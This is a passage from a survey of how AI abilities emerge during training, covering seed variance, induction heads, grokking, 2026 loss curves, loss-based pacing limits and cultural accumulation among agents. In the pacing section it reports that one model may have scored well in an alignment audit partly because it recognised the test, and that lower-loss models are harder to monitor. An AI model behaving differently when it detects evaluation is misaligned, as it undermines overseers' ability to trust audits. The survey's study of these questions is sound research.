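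A graph based on one run per size can therefore show a jump where the probability of success rose gradually. Suppose the probability that a run succeeds is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five increasing sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has about a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single change from failure to success, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. It has about a 41 per cent chance of seeing success at one size followed by failure at a larger one. In the remaining cases, all five models succeed or all five fail.

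In the addition experiments, both the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually with model size. The main exception was at a minimum size of three layers or two attention heads per layer, where highly successful runs suddenly began to appear, though most runs still failed. Some runs can therefore learn an ability at a size well below the size at which a typical run does, so a single failed test is weak evidence that models of that size are incapable.

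Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups appeared only because accuracy marks each answer as entirely right or wrong. They replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and still found the two groups.

They found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took a version with half a billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on news text mixed with different proportions of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used 80 seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, some runs stayed near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing among four options. When exam questions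 made up more than 20 per cent of the data, every run scored around 25 per cent or higher.

The runs also split into groups by their loss on the exam, but not by their pretraining loss. However, much of this jump was due to the format of the answers. The runs near zero had failed to produce valid multiple-choice responses, so their scores are a poor measure of their knowledge. Replacing two layers also only approximates retraining a whole model with a new seed.

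Averaging over random seeds avoids treating one lucky run as typical, but it can hide jumps that occur in every run. If 100 runs each go from 0 to 100 per cent on a test within 200 steps, and these jumps are spread evenly between steps 20,000 and 80,000, the average climbs in almost a straight line for 60,000 steps. At step 50,000 the average is 50 per cent, but hardly any model scores close to that, because about half have the ability and the rest do not. Someone monitoring a single run would see the whole change within 200 steps.

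The average across runs can also jump. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, so they tested which rule the models applied to new sentences. When 10 per cent of the other training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent, although some runs had still learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

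Averaging the loss over text can hide jumps, as averaging over seeds can. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the total loss into contributions from groups of examples whose losses changed in similar ways. In models trained on arithmetic and on English, they found breakthroughs in particular skills that the overall loss curve hid.

### Induction heads

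The copying ability in the Pythia runs depends on a pair of attention heads in different layers, a mechanism that researchers understand well in small models. Suppose a text mentions Ottoline Vance, with each name a single token, and later repeats "Ottoline." The mechanism then takes two steps to make "Vance" a likely next token.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Vance" now carries a record that "Ottoline" came just before.
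2. When the model reaches the second "Ottoline", the induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token. It finds "Vance" there and raises the probability that "Vance" comes next.

The mechanism works for names that never occurred in training because it relies on the order of tokens in the current text. The induction head has no records to match until the previous-token head supplies them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes previous-token heads forming first and induction heads building on them. Howe could use the previous-token head as a precursor because it forms first.

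Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models during training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by subtracting the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th (*e*^0.4 ≈ 1.49). Induction heads formed in the same period.

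The change was large enough to produce a visible bump in the overall loss curve. It also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" more than once before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, models were more likely to predict "Dursley" again, so their loss on "Potter" rose. Copying had changed the models' predictions, for better and worse, which a change in scoring alone could not have done.

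Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads caused the improvement. A standard one-layer model cannot form the two-step mechanism, and such models never gained much in-context learning. They then altered the architecture so that a single head could combine information about a token and the one before it. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

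The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each model and did not remove heads from these models, so some other change could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

Copying may emerge suddenly partly because the two heads depend on each other. As a simplified illustration, suppose the strength of copying is *x* × *y*, where *x* and *y* are the strengths of the two heads, and training strengthens each head in proportion to the strength of the other. If both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially. Halfway through the time they need to reach 1, both are at 0.1, but copying is only at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. About three-quarters of the rise in copying comes in the last 15 per cent of the time.

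Mathematical work on a simplified version of training supports the idea that a few quantities control the timing of jumps. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training on their simplified task moves the parameters in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of these accounted for the formation of an induction head. The time this took grew roughly with the square of the length of the text, which fits the longer periods without progress that Baherwani and colleagues saw on longer sequences.

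### Grokking and hidden progress

The clearest evidence of hidden progress comes from grokking, in which a network quickly learns its training examples but fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly succeeds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a small network that learned addition on a cycle of 113 numbers. Sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

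The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent (about 3,830) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training set, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The researchers worked out how the trained network added. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles, much as one turns a clock hand by *a* hours and then by *b* more. It scored each possible answer *c* by

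cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With a single value of *k*, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network added the results for five values, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved performance.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss once with only the five frequencies left in, to see how well the mechanism worked alone, and once with those frequencies taken out, to see how much the network relied on it. Both measures changed steadily well before the jump. The network had first memorised its examples and then gradually built this general mechanism, while the memorised answers continued to interfere on new sums. Accuracy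 on new sums jumped later, when weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters, removed what the network had memorised.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising mechanisms. Weight decay favours whichever produces confident answers with smaller parameters. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this account predicted previously unobserved effects, which experiments then confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when its training continues on too few examples.

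Hidden progress of this kind is much easier to find afterwards than at the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive measures of it from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not have known which five frequencies to watch before the network had settled on them. Their network also trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, and it grokked only with weight decay or a similar constraint. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the jumps in their own models, where performance on the training task itself changed suddenly.

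Progress can stay hidden even when a network never sees the same example twice. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell whether a string of random bits had an odd or even number of ones in a few secret positions. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Knowing only two of the three is no better than a coin toss for predicting the answer, so accuracy doesn't show when a guess at the positions is nearly right. Most networks showed no visible improvement for a long time, and then their errors fell rapidly.

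Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start. If the jump came from a blind search that eventually got lucky, like the rare leaps in the model by Kolodny and colleagues, about 1 per cent of the trials, or 10,000, would have succeeded within the first hundredth of the average time. The timing depended mainly on the network's random starting values and much less on which examples it then received.

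Their mathematical analysis explains how a network can improve without its score visibly changing. Each training step slightly strengthens the influence of the secret positions relative to the others, but the answers stay close to random until that influence is strong. In an idealised network, the error rate stays at or above 49 per cent for almost all the time before it succeeds. Whether learning the same problem looks sudden also depends on the network's design, since two of the types they tested improved steadily from the beginning.

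### Where the jump occurs

The cases differ in how far the suddenness extends below the test score.

| What jumps | Examples | What changes more gradually | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen score | GPT-3's arithmetic under exact match | Accuracy on each symbol | Give partial credit and use more questions |
| The model's behaviour | Grokking, secret-position problems | The mechanism inside the model | Measure the mechanism at earlier checkpoints |
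| The mechanism itself | Attention patterns in Pythia and in the artificial tasks | No measure yet found that accounts for most of the change | Save checkpoints closely and track individual parts |

Testers can often see the improvement in answers they already have when only the score jumps. If behaviour jumps while the mechanism grows gradually, better scoring alone will not help, and testers need to know what to measure inside the model. The secret-position problems are the clearest example, because the answers stay almost random until the end.

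The claim that a mechanism itself jumped is the hardest to establish. Training changes the parameters in small steps, so some quantity always changes gradually, and a case may move up a row in the table when somebody finds that quantity. Grokking moved up after Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network added. Induction heads fall between the last two rows, because the previous-token head can be well developed before copying begins, while the induction head forms quickly. In the artificial tasks, by contrast, the attention patterns and the loss changed together, and the researchers identified no earlier sign of the change.

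Some jumps between models of different sizes fit none of these rows. If the smaller model had an unlucky random seed and the larger one a lucky seed, the difference between them does not show that either learned suddenly, or that the smaller design could not have learned. Only more runs at the same size can reveal whether luck played a part. These runs are usually too expensive for the largest models, so the role of luck in a jump from one generation to the next often remains unknown.

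## Trends from one generation of models to the next

Developers usually train a large model only once, but they can still compare it with earlier models. If each generation improves on the last by a similar amount, the trend gives some warning of what the next one will be able to do. Whether the improvement is steady depends on the measure. Pretraining loss is an important measure, but until recently outsiders didn't have it for the leading models because AI companies rarely disclose it.

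In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later with Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about whether companies should use loss to limit the pace of development.

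### Two loss curves

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. It reported the results as log-perplexity, which is the same as the average loss per token, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). *e*^(−loss) gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct token.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, and a newer internal model reached 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' data. These four losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40, 47 and 48 per cent, respectively.

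The loss fell unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

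Part of this shape may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for the change. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 900 in total. If a new tokenizer divides the file into 950 tokens and a new model predicts it exactly as well, the loss per token rises to 900 ÷ 950, or about 0.95. This could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

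The pattern might also arise because the models were tested on code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov tested 19 open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous material correlated strongly, so code is probably not the main cause of the pattern, provided that OpenAI's models behave like the open ones.

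Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. 机器之心 describes a much steeper fall in 2026, but this depends largely on unreleased models. The best internal model had reached 0.225 by November, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. The strongest model released by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237, a fall of only about 0.022 a year. OpenAI's acceleration does not depend on its internal model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their fit.

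### Loss levels and abilities

Pachocki links particular levels of loss to particular abilities. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), models with a loss below 0.8 brought transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 produced a series of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68.

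If the 2026 pace continued from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months (0.032 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.21 years) and 0.68 in about four months. At the earlier pace, it would take about one and a half years to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half to reach 0.68. The date therefore depends almost entirely on which pace applies, and the faster one is based on less than a year of data.

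Even a good forecast of a model's loss would not establish what the model could do at that loss. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched past abilities to loss levels after seeing both. The range from 0.70 to 0.68 is a real prediction, but "transformative" is so broad that many outcomes could seem to confirm it. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2022 when they tried to predict scores from loss.

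### Equal loss and unequal ability

Abilities can also change greatly while the loss stays the same. 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, both report that Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmark tests into a single scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
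|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss is measured before that phase, so it doesn't reflect what the phase adds. Pachocki also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not lower the loss. A model may therefore become much better at solving problems without becoming better at predicting the next word of a text.

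The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the training itself and how much from the extra computation that o3 spends on each answer. In either case, predicting abilities from loss is difficult, because GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, not the most.

Ivanov estimated how much models improve in ways that the loss does not capture, by fitting an equation of the form

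score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

to the 19 open models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The value of *c* was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent range of 4.8 to 9.0. In other words, a model released a year later than another with the same loss would typically score about 7 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so about half of their progress (6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52 per cent) would have occurred at a constant loss.

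Progress at OpenAI looks different on each measure. From 2023 to 2025, the loss hardly changed, while reasoning models raised the index. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but METR found no similarly large acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心.

### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number, it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

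Thresholds for training computation have become less informative about a model's ability. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available. Laws in California and New York use that number as a threshold for defining frontier models. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven so much of the recent gains that loss is now a much better measure of a model's ability than total training computation.

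Kaplan nevertheless sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, companies could easily distort it, and a limit could push them towards riskier training. The OpenAI figures illustrate the first drawback, since a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

A company could report a worse loss without making its product worse, by changing how it ends pretraining or by training partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. It would have little reason not to, because customers do not pay for a low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every token that contains it. Since −ln 0 is infinite, the model's average loss on ordinary text would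 be infinite, although it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but might struggle to tell whether a subtler change was an honest technical choice.

The concern is that companies would compensate for a limit with more intensive reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models, which could make training riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and intensive training can amplify a mistake in how any one of them rewards behaviour. Kaplan compared four models that went through post-training at the same time. The stronger the pretrained model, the lower (better) its score for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

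This is weak evidence that stronger pretraining is safer. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being in a test, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also accepts OpenAI's finding that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, but he expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well.

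Larsen and colleagues favour a limit on loss despite such problems, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They think post-training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Ivanov's result suggests that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if open models are representative. The actual slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer lower the loss would put more effort into improving their models in other ways.

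A limit could also create a jump. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they could not yet use. Suppose a limit lasts six months and companies would otherwise have lowered the loss at the 2026 rate. The limit would delay a reduction of 0.078, which would take about three and a half years at the rate of 2022 to 2025. A company that then applied all the stored methods could make much of that reduction in one step. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay still provides extra time, and that companies might lift the limit gradually or never. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on the methods.

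Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a capability index that developers apply after post-training. Companies would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and test whether a model can evade monitoring. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures for models that the public cannot use.

### The size of a discontinuity

To judge whether a new model is a break from the past, it helps to express the improvement in time. One can define the size of a discontinuity as

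years of progress = size of the step ÷ earlier rate of improvement per year.

The research group AI Impacts used this kind of measure in *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a survey of technological history. The survey found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure. It found another 53 that were smaller or less certain. The researchers were looking for discontinuities, so these counts do not show how often an ordinary technology has one.

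The result depends heavily on which earlier rate is used. OpenAI's internal model had a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. That difference equals about 16 months of progress at the rate before February 2026, but just over two months at the rate since then.

On Epoch AI's own version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. Epoch AI had earlier put the trend at about 14 points a year, at which rate a 5-point rise would take 5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or about 130 days. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and Fable 5.2 came out 67 days later, on 9 November. The rise therefore came about nine weeks sooner than the trend implied.

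Ivanov cites a faster Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year, which shortens the lead to about six weeks. The calculation also assumes that GPT-6 Astra was on the trend line. If it was slightly below, part of Fable 5.2's rise only brought it up to the line. Fable 5.2 beat the trend by weeks, whereas AI Impacts was counting leads of decades and centuries. One such result is not enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper.

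Anthropic's internal models appear to have improved faster. On the company's version of the index, which gives different scores from Epoch AI's, they scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. If the usual trend also applied on that scale, this 10.5-point gain would take between seven and a half and nine months. Three scores are too few to establish a new trend, but they show how a company's releases can hide its progress. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on this scale. If Anthropic released the November model next, the public would see a single step of 6.9 points, without the September model in between.

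### A steady index and a rush of theorems

In 2026, AI's progress in mathematics seemed far more abrupt than its progress on the index. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had produced a result on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Daniel Litt thought the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, but guessed that such cases were "actually not that rare", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. By early August, OpenAI had published ten more proofs.

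Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November, mathematicians at Anthropic worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. 虎嗅网 reports that they published about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and that other mathematicians confirmed the result. An index following its usual trend would have gained about 6 points from May to October.

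These facts are compatible because an index averages over many tasks, while proving a theorem is a single task with a threshold. A proof with one gap fails, as it would under all-or-nothing scoring, so a model can get steadily closer to a solution without any visible result. If many problems have similar thresholds, a small rise in ability can make many of them solvable.

Suppose a hypothetical list of 4,000 open problems has difficulties that follow a bell curve centred on 200 index points, with a standard deviation of 15, and a model solves every problem at or below its own level. At 170 points it would solve about 91 problems, at 175 about 191, and at 180 about 365. The number roughly doubles with every 5 points, or about every four months if the index rises 14 points a year. The number of solved problems therefore grows rapidly even though the index rises steadily, but this is still slower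 than a rise from ten to several hundred in two months.

The rest of such a rise can come from more effort, either trying more problems or making more attempts at each. Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model had some success on 372, about 9 per cent. An earlier model able to solve 4 per cent would have solved about 160, but only if somebody had asked it to try them all. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem in one attempt has about a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.98^50).

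Publishing results in batches makes the change look even more sudden. The 722 manuscripts appeared on one day, but the model presumably did not solve all the problems that day. Counting solved problems by publication date would therefore show a misleading burst.

None of this rules out a real jump in mathematical ability. The best test would be to give the October list to several earlier models, with the same prompts and budget, and count how many problems each solved. The published successes can't replace that test because they don't show how many attempts failed. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI said each of its ten earlier proofs cost less than $2,000, but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Ten successes in 20 attempts would suggest a much stronger model than ten in 2,000, which would change the comparison with October.

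## How far findings about human culture apply to learned agents

The evidence from toolmaking, contests and models of invention suggests an argument by analogy about learned agents, meaning AI systems that acquire their abilities through training. It has four steps:

1. Most human innovations build on intermediate forms that people kept.
2. Learned agents acquire abilities through a process that is similar in the relevant respects.
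3. Most of their abilities will therefore have intermediates too.
4. Developers will be able to observe those intermediates and recognise them in time.

The claim that human innovation builds gradually on earlier work is well supported where researchers can trace who built on what. In the MathWorks contests, most entries that took the lead were tweaks to earlier ones, and even the leaps consisted largely of existing code. The stone tool record fits the claim but can't establish it, because nobody knows which toolmakers learned from which. The rest of the argument depends on how similar a training run is to a culture, and on whether the existence of intermediate steps is enough to warn people that a new capability is coming.

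### A culture and a training run compared

| | Human culture | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Many designs and habits, side by side | One set of parameters, which changes at every step |
| What lasts | Whatever people remember, use, teach or write down | Whatever the latest parameters still encode |
| What earns a reward | Usefulness, but also popularity | Lower prediction error, then higher scores on tasks |
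| How parts combine | Somebody who knows two things tries them together | Training text or a task requires both at once |
| What disappears | Tools that nobody remembers or needs | Skills that later training weakens |

Inventors often change a tool without knowing whether the change will help. In pretraining, an algorithm calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error on the current text, then makes it. Each set of parameters comes from a slightly different earlier set, so in one sense every ability has intermediates. But these intermediates may have no noticeable use, as in the secret-position problems, whereas people keep a stepping stone because it is useful.

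Reinforcement learning is closer to human trial and error. When only complete solutions earn a reward, the model has to produce one by chance before training can make it more frequent.

A training run also has no population. In Derex and Boyd's virus game, separate pairs preserved different discoveries, but a training run has only its current parameters. Running many copies of a model doesn't fully solve this, because the copies tend to produce similar things. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that text by language models in long simulations was less varied than human text on the same topics, and that more detailed personas did not meaningfully help.

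The best evidence for a similarity between cultures and single learners comes from an experiment with people. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 participants in ten chains of eight. Each participant had two lives in each of ten unfamiliar video games and then wrote a message for the next player. Players completed about 1.5 more levels with each generation. Other participants played alone with unlimited lives, and their learning curves looked much like those of the chains. The areas under the two sets of curves correlated at 0.87 across games.

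That correlation arises partly because some games are harder than others for everyone. The lone players were also adults who already knew about keys, doors and monsters. A randomly initialized network has no such knowledge, while a pretrained language model has absorbed a great deal of human culture before its first task.

### Hide-and-seek with and without human knowledge

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents acquired skills in stages without human examples (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and fixed walls. Hiders scored +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents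 began with random parameters and earned nothing for using objects.

| What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
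| Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later still |

Each strategy gave the other team a reason to find a new one, much as the fishing net gave people a reason to make weights. As a defence, the hiders left the ramps locked at the edge of the arena, but the seekers then used those same ramps to climb onto boxes. They could "surf" to the shelter because the simulation let agents propel themselves while holding the box they stood on.

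Baker and colleagues expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. Box surfing appeared after another 270 million games, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages combined. A long period without new strategies was therefore poor evidence that learning had finished.

The reward was also a poor guide to what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered how to stop box surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Such measures are easy to choose for someone who has watched the games and knows what a ramp is for, but much harder to choose in advance for an unexpected skill.

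*AgentGarten* (2026) revisits hide-and-seek with agents that use a pretrained model. One hider arranges the scene, and one seeker then searches it. The agents see only generated images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they review their play and write lessons for the next round. In the recorded run, hiders built a shelter by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games).

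The researchers caution that these numbers do not measure relative learning efficiency, because the new agents already had general knowledge of objects and tools. Many of the stepping stones behind their skills lay in human history and pretraining, so anyone watching only the ten rounds would have missed them. Shelters still came before ramps, as in 2019. That order makes sense because a seeker has little use for a ramp until something blocks the way, but one run is weak evidence that the order is fixed.

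### Cultural accumulation among artificial agents

Researchers have also given artificial agents something closer to a culture, in which each generation learns from the last. In one version of the experiments in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), every new generation began with random parameters. New agents could watch a trained agent from the previous generation but not copy its parameters. Their chance of seeing it fell steadily to zero during training, so they had to learn to act alone.

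In one task, agents had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, with a point for each correct prediction and a penalty for each mistake. After a single handover from one generation to the next, they outperformed an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. Agents that built on earlier generations also did better than an agent trained in a single long run when they had to visit goals in a hidden order. On a route-planning task, agents improved over two generations but little after that.

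Part of this advantage came from starting afresh, because an agent that trains alone for a long time can settle early on a mediocre strategy. Resetting the last two layers of its network also reduced this problem, and combining resets with generations worked best. The researchers picked the best member of each generation for the next one to watch, whereas people have to work out for themselves who to copy.

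In another version, agents learned a new task within a single episode, without changes to their parameters. Agents that had practised with very accurate teachers accumulated less knowledge across generations, apparently because they relied too much on copying. The fully connected groups in the virus game had a similar problem.

Even simple agents can produce improvement over generations. Dalmaijer (2022), in *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory*, simulated the homing pigeon experiment with agents that followed four rules: head roughly towards the goal, stay near a partner, follow remembered landmarks and avoid sharp turns. When a naive agent replaced an experienced one every 12 journeys, routes improved with each generation. However, a route can't get shorter than a straight line, and the agents never combined separate discoveries or built one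 skill on another. Agents can therefore meet the core definition of cumulative culture without being able to build complex abilities from simpler ones.

Agents that use language can pass on more, but they can also mislead their successors. *Language and Experience* (2025) repeated the video game experiment with model learners over ten generations. The learners improved in every game they had not mastered at the start, with occasional setbacks in two. One reason for the setbacks was that a message could describe only one of two workable strategies, which steered later players away from the other.

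Whether agents can build on one another's work also depends on whether that work remains available to reuse. In *TerraLingua* (2026), populations of language-model agents produced long lines of related artefacts only when they could reuse and extend earlier ones, and the lines stayed short when agents could pass on culture only through messages. *GlossoGen* (2026) found that agents could learn invented languages they could not construct alone. A test of what an agent can invent by itself may therefore underestimate what it can do after contact with a stronger agent.

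### Whether abilities build on earlier ones

Researchers can also check directly whether a model learns simple skills before the abilities that combine them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints of public models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted an ability as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

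Abilities appeared in a similar order in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite ability appeared no earlier than either of its two parts. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three.

This moderately supports the idea that abilities have intermediates. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, and a composite that first appeared at the same checkpoint as its parts counted as appearing "no earlier" than they did. The fixed threshold also favours the expected order. If a model performs each of two parts correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently, it gets both right only 72 per cent of the time. The parts would pass an 80 per cent threshold before the composite, even if all three were improving together.

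Training experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers can leave a component skill out of training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) taught a small model to recall facts about invented people and to find facts in a supplied text. The composite task required both skills. For example, the text might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model had to recall the editor's business partner.

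A model that had learned both skills separately answered only 24 to 35 per cent of composite questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar they were. Reinforcement learning on composite questions then nearly doubled its performance. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well after the same training. Once a model had learned both skills, just 50 composite examples improved its performance significantly. A model may therefore have all the parts of an ability for a long time and then need little further training to combine them.

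### Why an intermediate may give no warning

Even if every dangerous ability arose through intermediate steps, developers would still have to know which steps to look for, have a test that could detect them, and find them early enough to act.

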